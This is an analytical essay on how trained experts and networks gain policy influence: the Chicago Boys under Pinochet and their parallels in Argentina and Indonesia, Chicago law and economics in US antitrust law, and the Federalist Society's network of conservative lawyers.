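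The programme fulfilled its contract quickly and cheaply. Its graduates began to change the teaching at the Catholic University in October 1958, and de Castro eventually became dean.

It is less clear how much more its founders intended. In *Pinochet's Economists*, Valdés (1995), a political scientist whom Pinochet had exiled, credits Chile's later transformation to the group's ideological mission combined with Pinochet's authoritarian rule. He also thinks the United States used the exchange to spread an ideology. Patterson certainly wanted to change what Chileans learned, and he later repeated the experiment in Argentina. But if the University of Chile had said yes, the graduates would have returned to a faculty full of opponents, and nobody in 1956 was planning for a military government.

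Training did not determine what the students believed, either. Ricardo Ffrench-Davis, another of the six doctors, became a prominent critic of Pinochet's economic policy. André Gunder Frank, who took his doctorate at Chicago in 1957, became a Marxist revolutionary. Some "Chicago Boys" never studied at Chicago. Piñera, who designed Chile's private pension system, went to Harvard.

### Fifteen years in one faculty

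Businessmen gave the economists their first opening outside the university. In 1967 and 1968 the economists taught a course for leading industrialists in the offices of the manufacturers' association. The industrialists then asked them to help write a programme for Jorge Alessandri, the right's candidate in the 1970 presidential election. De Castro recounts this in his prologue to *El Ladrillo* (Centro de Estudios Públicos, 1992). The programme would have opened the economy to foreign trade, freed prices, created a capital market and replaced the pension system. These measures make up most of what the group later did in government.

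De Castro presented it to Alessandri's advisers between April and June 1970. The businessmen running the campaign said they agreed with it but wanted to go much more slowly, which the economists thought would guarantee failure. By de Castro's account, Alessandri called the disagreement mostly semantic and asked everyone to keep helping. But Montes writes that not even Alessandri gave the group's ideas credit. Alessandri lost the election to Salvador Allende, a Marxist, who won with 36.2 percent of the vote.

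Allende's government took over much of the economy. Montes cites estimates that the state development corporation owned 46 firms in 1970 and controlled 488 in 1973, by which time officials were setting more than 3,000 retail prices. In the first year, the economy grew 8.9 percent and unemployment was 3.8 percent. But the government was printing money to pay for its programmes, and by August 1973 prices were rising at an annual rate of almost 1,000 percent.

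The economists started meeting again, and from March 1973 they usually met one evening a week. They produced a plan so thick that people called it "El Ladrillo", the brick. It attributed Chile's troubles to forty years of state intervention as well as to Allende. That September, the group's allies in the national planning office added a preface saying that the group had deliberately ignored any political restrictions that might exist when the policies began, and that applying only part of the plan could cause serious distortions. Such a plan is hard to pass through a parliament because every party wants to remove something.

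Accounts differ on whom the economists were writing for. De Castro insists that only one member of the group had contact with the navy's commanders and that the rest didn't suspect it. Reinhardt writes that the navy had asked for the document. De Castro had an obvious reason to prefer his version. But when the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, some chapters were still on the typist's desk and one was in the typewriter, which supports the idea that the coup surprised the group.

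### Into the ministries

The commanders apparently had copies of "El Ladrillo" on their desks the next day, but they did little with it for a year and a half. A rear admiral ran the finance ministry, and the Chicago Boys became advisers who had rivals. According to Bunk's *When Milton Friedman Met Pinochet*, many officers wanted to keep a large role for the state, and business groups wanted to keep their tariffs.

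Inflation was 606 percent in 1973 and still 369 percent in 1974. In March 1975 Friedman and Harberger came to Santiago for a week of seminars. A private foundation tied to a Chilean bank had invited them, and they spent 45 minutes with Pinochet during the visit. Friedman recommended a "shock treatment" of deep spending cuts and much slower growth of the money supply. In April the government announced such a plan.

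Montes shows that Friedman did not write Chile's policy, though the sequence of events makes it look as if he did and many of his critics believed so. A Chilean magazine reported on 3 April that the shock programme was already under way, that it came from the government's own analysis, and that it would be milder than what the visitors proposed. When Friedman sent Pinochet written advice later that month, Pinochet replied that it largely matched the existing plan. The visit probably strengthened the local economists' position, but Chicago's influence came from years of teaching.

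Jorge Cauas, the finance minister who announced the programme, had studied at Columbia and belonged to the Christian Democrats, a centrist party. De Castro was economy minister, then finance minister from the end of 1976 until April 1982. His colleagues ran the central bank and the planning office. Together they cut the average tariff from about 100 percent to a uniform 10 percent, sold most of the state's companies, and in 1981 moved workers' pensions into private accounts.

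Even then, the economists did not control everything. The armed forces kept their own state pensions. The big copper mines that Allende had nationalized stayed in public hands, and a tenth of their export sales still paid for weapons.

### Two slumps

According to a Chilean magazine, Friedman told Pinochet that the suffering would last three months. Output fell by about 13 percent in 1975, and that September the *New York Times* reported unemployment of around 20 percent. Inflation came down slowly, and the economy then grew fast for several years. By 1981 inflation was below 10 percent and admirers spoke of a miracle.

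In 1982 Chile had its worst economic crash since the 1930s. De Castro had fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar in 1979 to bring inflation down. Chilean prices kept rising faster than American ones, which made Chilean goods uncompetitive. Meanwhile, banks and companies borrowed heavily in dollars because the exchange rate seemed safe. Friedman backed the fixed rate on a second visit in November 1981. The United States then went into recession, and foreign lenders largely stopped lending. When the government devalued the peso in June 1982, borrowers could not repay their dollar loans. Output fell by 14 percent that year, and unemployment reached 30 percent in 1983, according to figures in Vanguardia, a Mexican newspaper. (Unemployment estimates that high include people on emergency work schemes.) The state had to take over several of the banks it had recently sold.

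Pinochet dismissed ministers, raised tariffs for a while and regulated the banks more tightly, but he did not abandon the model. De Castro later wrote that the credit for keeping it belonged "entirely" to Pinochet.

### What the dictator supplied

De Castro's tribute amounts to an admission that the economists needed a ruler who had closed Congress and broken the unions, and who could impose a slump on the country twice without facing an election. They had a team, a faculty and a programme by 1970, but these gave them no control of policy under an elected government. Deputies of Chile's centre-left coalition reached a similar conclusion in a report that the opposition refused to sign. Archivo Chile quotes their finding that the privatizations would have been "totally unviable" in a democracy with solid institutions.

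But the dictatorship did not need these particular economists. Generals do not naturally believe in free markets, as de Castro remarked, and Brazil's military government of the same period built up large state companies and protected them with high tariffs. Without the Chicago Boys, a Chilean junta would surely have tried to stop inflation and return confiscated farms, but it is much less likely to have cut tariffs to 10 percent. The training therefore seems to have determined much of what the regime did, but to have had very little effect on whether a dictatorship took power.

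How long the effect lasted is less certain. Valdés points out that Chile was about ten years ahead of changes that later spread across Latin America. If so, a democratic Chile might have opened its economy around 1990 along with its neighbours, in which case the Chicago Boys changed only the timing and severity of the reforms.

### Mendoza and Jakarta

Patterson and Harberger tried the same thing in Argentina. *El desembarco de los Chicago Boys en América Latina* (Velasco Cicchitti, 2019) describes the Programa Cuyo, named after a university in Mendoza. American aid helped pay for the program. Professors from Chicago and the Catholic University of Chile taught a two-year master's course there to three groups of students between 1962 and 1966, and more than twenty teachers and graduates went on to Chicago.

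Former scholarship holders took over the economics faculty at Cuyo, as had happened in Santiago, though more slowly. They rewrote the curriculum in 1985 and again in 1998. The people they pushed aside were followers of the Austrian school, to which Hayek belonged, rather than socialists, and one of them couldn't bear the use of mathematics in economics. Velasco Cicchitti, who teaches at Cuyo and dislikes the result, says the newcomers won by numbers.

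Training economists did not give Chicago control of policy in Argentina. Like Chile, Argentina had a brutal dictatorship, which lasted from 1976 to 1983, and a Chicago graduate, Adolfo Diz, ran its central bank for five of those years. The government deregulated the banks and cut some tariffs. But the army, navy and air force had divided control of the state among themselves, and they would not accept mass unemployment or give up their factories. Economists with Chicago doctorates gained more power in the 1990s under Carlos Menem, an elected president who took office during hyperinflation. Two of them, Roque Fernández and Pedro Pou, had been among the first researchers at CEMA, a centre in Buenos Aires. *Programa Cuyo* (Sjaastad, 2011) traces CEMA's ties with Chicago back to Mendoza.

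So neither training a group of economists nor having a dictatorship was enough to bring that group to power, and in Argentina a dictatorship was not necessary. The comparison between Mendoza and the Catholic University is imperfect, because Mendoza is a provincial city about a thousand kilometres from Buenos Aires, while the Catholic University educated Chile's economic and political elite.

Indonesia is closer to the Chilean pattern, though the economists' doctrine was different. From the late 1950s, the Ford Foundation paid for economists from the University of Indonesia to study in the United States, mostly at Berkeley. After returning, they also taught at the army's staff college, so senior officers already knew them when General Suharto took power in 1966. By then, the army and its allies had killed at least half a million people. Suharto made these economists his economic team, which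 critics called the Berkeley Mafia. Widjojo Nitisastro ran the planning agency and Ali Wardhana ran the finance ministry. Inflation fell from over 600 percent in 1966 to about 10 percent three years later.

They believed in planning and were not free-market purists. A similar route brought different ideas into government, so free-market doctrine does not explain how these economists gained access. Their influence also depended heavily on Suharto's needs. During the oil boom of the 1970s, he let nationalist officials and the state oil company spend the revenue on projects the economists opposed. He listened to the economists again when oil prices fell in the 1980s.

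All three programmes are famous because their graduates gained power or came close. American agencies and foundations paid for many other foreign students in these years, and a fair estimate of the effects of such training would have to include them.

### Advice to a government that kills

According to official reports, Pinochet's regime killed or disappeared 3,197 people. Montes adds that the regime held at least 40,000 political prisoners, most of whom were ill-treated or tortured, and that around 180,000 people had to leave the country.

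Orlando Letelier, who had been a minister under Allende, argued in August 1976 that the economists' programme was inseparable from this violence. He called Friedman its "intellectual architect". Three weeks later Pinochet's secret police killed him with a car bomb in Washington. Frank, in an open letter to his former teachers, described the policy as equilibrium "on the point of a bayonet". The objection is that Chileans never consented to the programme, and had voted down a candidate whose economists proposed something like it, and that the people it hurt faced arrest by the regime if they organized against it.

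Friedman replied that giving advice was not an endorsement, and that nobody had picketed his home for advising communist governments. He turned down two honorary degrees from Chilean universities and lectured in Santiago on the fragility of freedom. He also thought that economic recovery would make a return to democracy more likely. This defence is fair for a visitor who stayed a week but much weaker for ministers who served for years.

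In a 2015 documentary, which The Nation's *The United States Didn't Just Help Topple Allende* reviews, de Castro says he knew nothing about the killings and torture. That is hard to believe of a senior minister when the foreign press was reporting them. Bunk quotes Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, as proud of his students' "willingness to work for a cruel dictator", because he thought the results were so good for Chile.

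Becker's argument at least addresses the problem, but it depends on two claims: that the reforms caused Chile's later growth, and that the economists did not prolong the dictatorship. The pro-market Archbridge Institute describes the usual evidence for the first claim as anecdotal. On the second, Friedman hoped that prosperity would bring democracy, yet the first large protests came in 1983, after the crash, and Pinochet lost his plebiscite in 1988, during a strong recovery. Together, these events don't fit a simple account in which good policy either kept him in power or brought him down.

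### What voters did with it

The opposition that won the first free election kept most of the economic model. From 1990, centre-left governments cut tariffs further and left the private pensions and the independent central bank in place, while they raised taxes, spent more on the poor and gave workers more rights. Defenders see this as consent after the fact, and to some extent it was, since these governments could have raised tariffs again and chose not to. But Pinochet had also left a constitution with appointed senators and high voting thresholds for major laws, which made policies much harder to repeal than to keep.

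The agreement broke down in 2019, when a rise in metro fares set off huge protests against inequality, low pensions and the legacy of the dictatorship. Gabriel Boric, a left-wing former student leader, won the presidency in 2021 promising to bury neoliberalism. Voters then rejected two draft constitutions, one mainly from the left and one mainly from the right. The economist Sebastián Edwards put the "downfall" of neoliberalism in the subtitle of *The Chile Project* (2023), his history of the Chicago Boys. Edwards opposed the dictatorship and fled Chile in 1977, according to Reason's *The Chicago Boys' Deal With the Devil*.

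José Antonio Kast won the presidential runoff in December 2025 with 58.16 percent of the vote and took office in March 2026 (Santos, 2026, *Chile Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*). His late brother Miguel was a Chicago Boy who served Pinochet as labour minister and head of the central bank. Yáñez (2026), in *Las duras lecciones de Kast en sus seis primeros meses*, counts a large package of economic reforms among the new president's main achievements in his first six months. Vásquez (2026), in *El regreso de Chile*, welcomed the change as a return to a model that Chileans had once widely supported. The World Socialist Web Site's *Kast's National Reconstruction Plan for Chile* (2026) called it "Chicago Boys 2.0".

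Kast campaigned heavily on crime and immigration, so his majority is weak evidence of what Chileans think about tariffs or pensions. Economists trained at Chicago disagree about his programme. One of them, Ffrench-Davis, warned in August 2026 that the government was repeating one of Pinochet's mistakes by cutting taxes and spending at the same time (El Ciudadano, *Economic Expert Warns Kast Repeats Dictatorial Mistakes with Tax Cuts*, 2026).

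## How did Chicago law and economics change American antitrust law?

The Chicago Boys needed a dictator to carry out their programme, but in the same decade other scholars from the University of Chicago helped to transform American antitrust law while Congress left the main statutes almost unchanged. Antitrust law bans monopolization and agreements that restrict competition. The scholars could change it without new legislation because the statutes are vague. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts "in restraint of trade", and the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Judges decide what these phrases mean, and officials at the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide which cases to bring. A movement could therefore change the law by persuading enough judges and officials, without persuading voters.

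### Protecting small firms

In the 1950s and 1960s, judges used antitrust law to keep prices down, protect small traders from larger, more efficient rivals, and limit the power of big business. In 1966 the Supreme Court blocked a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had only 7.5 percent of the city's grocery sales. The Department of Justice's 1968 merger guidelines were nearly as strict. Where the four largest firms had at least 75 percent of a market, the department would ordinarily object if a firm with 15 percent bought one with as little as 1 percent.

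Kovacic argues in *The Intellectual DNA of Modern U.S. Competition Law for Dominant Firm Conduct* that no other country has matched American policy towards dominant firms in those decades. In 1963 the Justice Department brought criminal charges against the United Fruit Company and some of its employees for supplying Los Angeles with too many bananas.

Courts also distrusted limits that manufacturers placed on their dealers. They could condemn a practice under a per se rule, which makes it illegal regardless of its effects in the particular case, or judge it under the rule of reason by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits.

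### The Chicago criticism

Aaron Director, an economist, taught antitrust at Chicago's law school from the 1940s. He took practices that judges regarded as abuses and worked out what a firm could gain from them. The Volker Fund, which had helped pay for the Mont Pèlerin meeting, also financed his antitrust research project in the 1950s. Director published little, and his ideas reached the courts mainly through younger scholars such as Robert Bork and Richard Posner.

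Suppose customers will pay at most $100 in total for a machine and the punched cards it uses. A company with a monopoly on the machine might force them to buy its cards as well, but it can't collect more than $100, because every dollar it adds to the price of the cards must come off the price of the machine. The company probably has some other reason for selling them together. Director's circle was equally sceptical of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to ruin a rival. The predator loses money on every sale, and it can recover the loss only if no new rival appears when it raises prices again.

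Bork turned such arguments into a general doctrine in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Under the consumer welfare standard, courts judge a practice only by its effects on the price, quantity and quality of what consumers buy, and disregard the fate of small firms and the political power of large ones. Members of the school thought any wider test would "politicize" the law, according to *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law*. Price-fixing between competitors would remain illegal, since it raises prices and gives consumers nothing in return.

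### A bicycle shop under both rules

An invented example shows how much depends on the standard. A manufacturer sells bicycles to shops for $100 each and makes $30 on each. Two shops in a town compete until the price is $110, which just covers their costs. Neither offers test rides or advice, because customers would use them and then buy from the other shop. Together the shops sell 700 bicycles a year.

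The manufacturer then gives one shop the exclusive right to sell its bicycles in the town. The shop opens a showroom, which raises its costs to $125 a bicycle, and charges $130. Sales rise to 1,000, because 300 people who would not have bought a bicycle without advice now do.

Under the rule of the late 1960s, a court would condemn this arrangement without looking at the figures, because the manufacturer had sold the bicycles and so could no longer control where the shops resold them. A court that applied the consumer welfare standard would check whether other brands were on sale in the town, since competition from them would limit what the shop could charge. It would also look at sales. Monopolies and cartels usually restrict output, so an increase from 700 to 1,000 suggests the exclusive territory is good for consumers.

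But it could still be bad for them. Suppose the original 700 buyers had no use for the advice, and a bicycle is worth $150 on average to the 300 new ones.

| | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| 700 original buyers, who each pay $20 more | −$14,000 |
| 300 new buyers, who each gain $20 | +$6,000 |
| The shop, which makes $5 on 1,000 bicycles | +$5,000 |
| The manufacturer, which makes $30 on 300 more bicycles | +$9,000 |
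| Total | +$6,000 |

Buyers as a group lose $8,000, although sales have risen and the total gain, including profits, is positive. Bork would have approved, because he used "consumer welfare" to mean that total. Many later judges and officials took the phrase to mean buyers' interests. The ambiguity probably helped the standard spread, since people who disagreed about whether to count profits could all support it.

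### From Schwinn to the merger guidelines

The strict rule came from *United States v. Arnold, Schwinn & Co.* (1967), a case about a bicycle manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that once a manufacturer had sold its goods, it could not restrict where or to whom the buyers resold them. The same restriction might be legal if the manufacturer kept ownership and used the shops as its agents, though a shopper would hardly notice the difference. Posner had argued the government's side as a young lawyer, and he later became one of the decision's best-known critics.

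Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Schwinn* in *Continental T. V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc* (1977). Sylvania, a small television manufacturer, allowed its dealers to sell only from approved locations, and one of them sued. The majority applied the rule of reason. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, cited both Bork and Posner and accepted that less competition between dealers of one brand could mean more competition between brands.

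The U.S. Supreme Court's choice to replace the whole *Schwinn* rule is better evidence of Chicago's influence than these citations, because it suggests that the economic argument had persuaded the majority. Sylvania could have won without any change to the rule. The appeals court had already decided in its favour because, as the Supreme Court noted, its restriction was less harmful than Schwinn's and its market share was different. Justice Byron White wanted to do the same, without overruling *Schwinn*. William & Mary Law School (2020) described the majority's decision as a "sea change" in the purpose the Court gave the Sherman Act and the economics it used.

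Bork's vocabulary entered the law in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), a case about whether ordinary consumers who said they had overpaid for hearing aids could claim damages from the manufacturers. The Court ruled that they could, and wrote that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription", a phrase it took from Bork's book. The phrase later helped defendants, although this ruling favored plaintiffs. Bork's reading of the 1890 congressional debates is disputed, because many scholars think Congress was also worried about small firms and the power of the trusts.

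The change reached merger policy in 1982. William Baxter, a law professor whom President Reagan had put in charge of antitrust at the Department of Justice, issued new guidelines. They defined a market by asking whether a single seller of the products in it could profitably raise the price by a small amount. They then measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

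H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When a firm with x percent of the market buys one with y percent, H rises by 2xy. The 15 percent firm that buys a 1 percent firm therefore adds 2 × 15 × 1 = 30 points. Under Baxter's guidelines, the department was unlikely to challenge an increase below 50 points even in a highly concentrated market, so it was now unlikely to challenge this merger, which the 1968 guidelines had ruled out.

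Enforcement changed just as much. Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022), in *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*, cite a count of at least 221 Department of Justice cases against monopolization, exclusionary practices and restrictions on dealers between 1955 and 1979. From 1980 to 1997 there were 22. Meanwhile, criminal cases rose from 21 to 61 a year as the department concentrated on price-fixing. The Chicago scholars had recommended roughly this shift.

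### Henry Manne's course for judges

Henry Manne, a law professor and early leader of the law and economics movement, wanted to teach judges directly. In 1976 his Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami, began offering federal judges an intensive course in basic economics at a beachside hotel. The course lasted two or three weeks and covered prices, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and a little statistics. The center paid the judges' expenses and let them bring their families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and the liberal economist Paul Samuelson, who usually talked about personal investing.

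Corporations and conservative foundations, including the Olin Foundation, paid for all this. Manne recalled that he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each in a letter that focused on antitrust, and that all eleven sent the money. Nearly half of federal judges took the course between 1976 and 1999.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, estimated what the course did to their decisions. Manne admitted judges in the order in which they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s more applied than he could take. The exact year in which a judge attended therefore depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a change in a judge's rulings is unlikely to reflect a change in the cases. In outline, the model was

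outcome of a case = judge effect + effect of that court in that year + γ × (1 if the judge has already attended, otherwise 0) + controls + error.

The coefficient γ measures how much judges changed after the course, compared with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Ash and colleagues left out judges who never attended, because their decisions had been following a different trend. This makes the comparison fairer, but the main results cover only judges who wanted to go, and mostly the first six years after the course.

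The researchers first scored published appeals court opinions from 1970 to 2005 by how close their words were to a list of terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". After the course, judges' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations in the short run, and by nearly half a standard deviation in the years before 1987, when economics was less familiar to lawyers. Judges did not use more statistical language, so they had apparently learned economic concepts but not the methods for testing them.

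The judges also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor agencies or the Environmental Protection Agency. In a smaller sample that other scholars had coded by hand, conservative votes on labor and regulation rose by 30 points in the short run, while votes on other subjects hardly changed. This contrast is reassuring because a general drift to the right would probably have changed votes on other subjects too.

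Trial judges also became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was larger for non-drug crimes, and small and statistically insignificant for drug crimes. Friedman always began his lectures with the case for legalizing drugs, so the difference may be another sign that judges absorbed what they heard.

In three of the study's four main analyses, judges had already begun to vote against the agencies more often in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. The earlier trend disappears when the researchers allow each judge to have a separate trend, and the jump after the course remains, but they admit that they can't rule out this kind of self-selection.

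The results also depend on weighting. Ash and colleagues count each judge's year equally. Counting each case equally instead gives more weight to busy courts and later years, and the effects on language and on votes against agencies no longer hold. For language, the researchers attribute this partly to timing, since the effect came early and the caseload grew later. That is plausible, but it means the result describes the early years of the course better than its whole history.

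They also estimate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by appeals court judges. This estimate is much less certain than the main findings because it uses an effect of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 7, so the data are compatible with no effect.

The evidence is weakest for antitrust, the subject that interested Manne's corporate donors. The short-run analysis had only about 100 cases, in which judges cast 313 votes. The best estimate is that the course made judges 1 percentage point more likely to vote against the party bringing an antitrust claim, but the margin of error runs from roughly 29 points less likely to 31 points more likely. The long-run estimates are all positive but mostly statistically insignificant. Ash and colleagues listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the effects of the course in the abstract of their 2022 working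 paper, but had dropped it from the abstract by 2024.

The timing is an even bigger problem for the claim that the course changed antitrust law. The Court decided *GTE Sylvania* a year after the course began. Lancieri and colleagues count only one Supreme Court justice who ever attended, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Court in 1993. Ash and colleagues count two, both appointed after 1988. By either count, the course did not produce the Court's 1977 and 1979 decisions, and Baxter was already convinced when he issued his guidelines. The study is good evidence that a short course can influence sitting judges, but at most this one helped a change already under way spread through the lower courts.

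### Harvard and big business

Chicago was not the only source of the new ideas. Kovacic, an FTC commissioner when he published his article in 2007, had often attributed the change mainly to Chicago's influence but came to doubt that explanation. He compares the origins of modern doctrine on dominant firms to a double helix, with one strand from Chicago and one from Harvard.

In 1975 the Harvard law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that courts normally presume a price legal if it is at or above average variable cost, meaning the costs that vary with output divided by the number of units produced. Kovacic thinks their proposal did more than any Chicago work to make courts reconsider predatory pricing. Chicago scholars disagreed with each other on the subject. Bork wanted courts to ignore predatory pricing claims altogether, while Posner thought prices below cost should sometimes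 be illegal. Kovacic also read the antitrust decisions of appeals judges appointed by Presidents Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush. None voted for defendants more consistently than Stephen Breyer, a Carter appointee and former colleague of Areeda and Turner.

The Harvard scholars favored restraint for partly different reasons. They worried that judges and juries could not reliably tell hard competition from abuse, so they wanted simple rules that would rarely punish a firm by mistake. People could accept this argument without sharing Chicago's confidence in markets. If Kovacic is right, courts would probably have retreated from some of the old rules even without Director and his students, though perhaps less far.

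This still leaves ideas as the main cause. Kovacic and Shapiro, in *Antitrust Policy*, argue that doctrine was bound to shift as economic thinking changed, because the statutes use economic concepts. Lancieri and colleagues, including Richard Posner's son Eric, think instead that Chicago's ideas prevailed for so long because they suited big business, which promoted them.

Voters did not ask for weaker antitrust enforcement. Polls and presidential speeches contain little demand for it, and most nominees to the agencies and the Supreme Court either praised antitrust or avoided the subject in their Senate hearings. David Souter spoke warmly of small business at his hearing and then voted against enforcement in 20 of 23 cases. In December 1980, Posner and the Chicago economist George Stigler advised Reagan's transition team to weaken enforcement through appointments and budget cuts, because going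 to Congress might antagonize influential groups.

By then, business had strong motives to oppose antitrust enforcement, because profits had fallen, imports were rising, and the government was trying to break up IBM and AT&T. Companies formed political action committees to fund candidates. Outside groups filed an average of 0.41 briefs per Supreme Court antitrust case before 1976 and 4.35 afterwards, most of them against enforcement. Before the mid-1970s, few heads of the antitrust agencies went on to work for big companies or the law firms that defended them. Since then, almost two-thirds have.

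This evidence shows motive and effort, but Lancieri and colleagues admit that they have "no smoking gun". The timing is also inconclusive. They cite a statistical study that dates the first drop in civil cases to 1972, before Manne's course and before most of the corporate lobbying they describe. But the government kept bringing very ambitious cases against dominant firms until the early 1980s, so when the decline began depends on whether one measures it by the number of cases or by their importance.

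Their best argument is that the law barely moved back even though many economists had rejected the simpler Chicago models by the 1990s. If judges merely followed the experts, the law should have changed too. Business support could explain this, but so could precedent, which makes courts slow to abandon a rule. Harvard's influence is another possible explanation. Yoo, in *Herbert Hovenkamp as Antitrust Oracle*, describes the school that grew up around Areeda's treatise as a reliable guide to how courts will decide new questions. That school's doubts about what courts can do well would remain even if any particular Chicago model failed.

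Jonathan Baker, a former FTC economist, argues in ProMarket that the new rules were a political settlement, not the result of business capturing the law. He agrees, however, that big business gained more from the change than any other broad interest group.

Powell's career shows how hard it is to separate the influence of Chicago's ideas from that of business money. In 1971, as a corporate lawyer, he wrote a memo to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urging business to organize and treat the courts as a "vast area of opportunity". Within months he was on the Supreme Court, and in 1977 he wrote the *GTE Sylvania* opinion, which cited Chicago scholars. He may have found their arguments convincing, welcome, or both. Economists and law professors certainly supplied the ideas behind the new law, since lobbyists alone are unlikely to have asked for more prosecutions of price-fixing. Business money probably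 helped those ideas spread and last, but nobody has measured by how much.

### The neo-Brandeisian reversal

In 2017 Lina Khan, a student at Yale Law School, published "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", an article named after Bork's book. Khan argued that investors had rewarded Amazon for putting growth ahead of profits, so predatory pricing could make sense after all. Amazon also runs a marketplace on which its competitors depend, and it can use what it learns about their sales to compete with them. A test that concentrates on current prices would miss both dangers. Khan's allies became known as neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who regarded very large companies as a threat to democracy.

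President Biden made Khan chair of the FTC in June 2021, four years after the article. Under Khan the FTC sued Amazon, banned most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, and revived a 1936 law against favouring large retailers with discounts. In 2023 the FTC and the Department of Justice issued stricter merger guidelines, under which a merger was presumed illegal if it raised the concentration index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. Baxter had said in 1982 that a challenge was likely at almost exactly these thresholds, so on this point the neo-Brandeisians restored the merger policy of the early Reagan years rather than that of the 1960s.

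Only part of this has lasted. A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban on non-compete clauses before it took effect, and the FTC stopped defending it in September 2025. That November the FTC lost its case to break up Meta, which it had first brought in 2020 under President Trump and refiled under Khan. But Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who succeeded Khan, announced in February 2025 that the 2023 merger guidelines would stay in force. He also continued the Amazon case, which the judge scheduled for trial in February 2027. Republican officials' willingness to sue large technology companies may be the more durable change.

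Courts still apply the consumer welfare standard in 2026, and *GTE Sylvania* is still good law. Khan reached a powerful office much faster than Director's students did, but an agency can withdraw its guidelines whenever its leaders change, and federal judges can reject its legal theories. Chicago's ideas had circulated for about twenty-five years before *GTE Sylvania*, and the Supreme Court had begun to adopt them by the time Reagan's appointees took over the agencies. The neo-Brandeisians, by contrast, took office while most judges still believed what Areeda and Bork had taught.

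## Did the Federalist Society work through its ideas or through its network of lawyers?

American conservatives faced the same problem a generation before Khan. Republican presidents made all six appointments to the Supreme Court between 1969 and 1981. Yet the Court legalized abortion nationwide in 1973, with three of Richard Nixon's four appointees in the majority. In 1982 a few students at Yale and the University of Chicago founded the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, because they thought liberals dominated the law schools and the legal profession. Six of the nine justices now have ties to it, according to Lynch's *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices* (2024).

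The society promoted originalism, the theory that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when people adopted it. It also introduced young conservatives to people who could hire them. Either activity could explain its success.

### A debating club without positions

The society's members lobby, take positions on policy, endorse nominees and candidates, and file briefs in court, but the society itself does none of these things. *Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence* (Hollis-Brusky, 2015) describes how it trains lawyers through events and encourages them to use the training in their jobs. At the time, the society had more than 40,000 members, about a quarter of them students, and its 200 student chapters held about 1,000 events a year.

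Teles, the historian of the conservative legal movement, calls this separation between the society and its members "boundary maintenance". It let libertarians and religious conservatives both belong to the society without voting on what it believed, and let judges attend without joining a lobby. In Confirmation Tales' *The Federalist Society Continues Its Great Success*, Ed Whelan, who estimates that he has spoken at more than 200 of the society's events, calls this rule one of the keys to its success. The society also preferred debates to speeches by conservatives, which Teles thinks attracted outsiders and kept members' ideas from going stale.

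The rule restrains the organization much more than the people who run it. Leonard Leo, a longtime leader of the society, advised Republican presidents on judges. According to a press report printed in a congressional hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2024), he helped Thomas Hardiman win confirmation to two judgeships and put him on Donald Trump's Supreme Court shortlist. Whelan complains that critics blame the society for what individuals do. He is right about the formal position, but Steven Calabresi, one of the founders, told Hollis-Brusky that he had wanted to create a network of alumni "shaped in a particular way", many of whom would go into government.

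The people who built the conservative legal movement learned by trial and error rather than following a master plan, according to Princeton University Press's description of Teles's 2008 book, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*.

### From student chapter to judgeship

A typical career in this network begins in a student chapter, where a first-year student hears visiting judges and professors and may help run events. The next step is a clerkship, usually a year spent helping a judge with research and drafting. Judges choose their own clerks, so a recommendation from someone they trust can matter a great deal, and a clerkship with the right appeals judge can lead to one at the Supreme Court. Former clerks then move into the Justice Department, the White House or a state attorney general's office, and presidents choose many of their judges from people in these jobs.

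According to Outside the Beltway's *Is the Federalist Society Nefarious?*, Brett Kavanaugh got his start through George Priest, a Yale professor who had long sponsored the society's chapter there. When a clerk left Judge Alex Kozinski after six weeks, Priest arranged for Kavanaugh to take the job. Kozinski's clerks often went on to clerk at the Supreme Court, as Kavanaugh did. But Priest knew Kavanaugh because they played basketball together, so they might well have become friends without the society.

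Whitney Hermandorfer followed the same route a generation later. She clerked for two justices with ties to the society, Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett, and ran a litigation unit for Tennessee's attorney general before Trump nominated her to an appeals court in 2025.

Conservatives needed such a route more than liberals did. A former member told Hollis-Brusky that liberals at Yale Law School already had a network, a way of talking and a set of books to read, while conservatives were a "rag-tag group". The founders told him early on that giving young conservatives credentials was crucial.

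### Membership as a signal

Justices appointed by Republican presidents, among them Harry Blackmun, John Paul Stevens and David Souter, had repeatedly disappointed conservatives. Some blamed the "Greenhouse effect", a supposed wish to please liberal Washington and Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*. A president who wanted to appoint a conservative judge for life therefore needed evidence that the candidate had held conservative views before there was anything to gain by professing them.

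Membership in the Federalist Society was evidence of a lawyer's convictions. FindLaw's *The Successes and Failures of Political Conservatism in Legal Academia and Practice* counts providing this easily recognized signal among the society's most important functions. In the 1980s, a student who joined at a liberal law school risked annoying professors and future employers, so someone without strong convictions had little reason to join.

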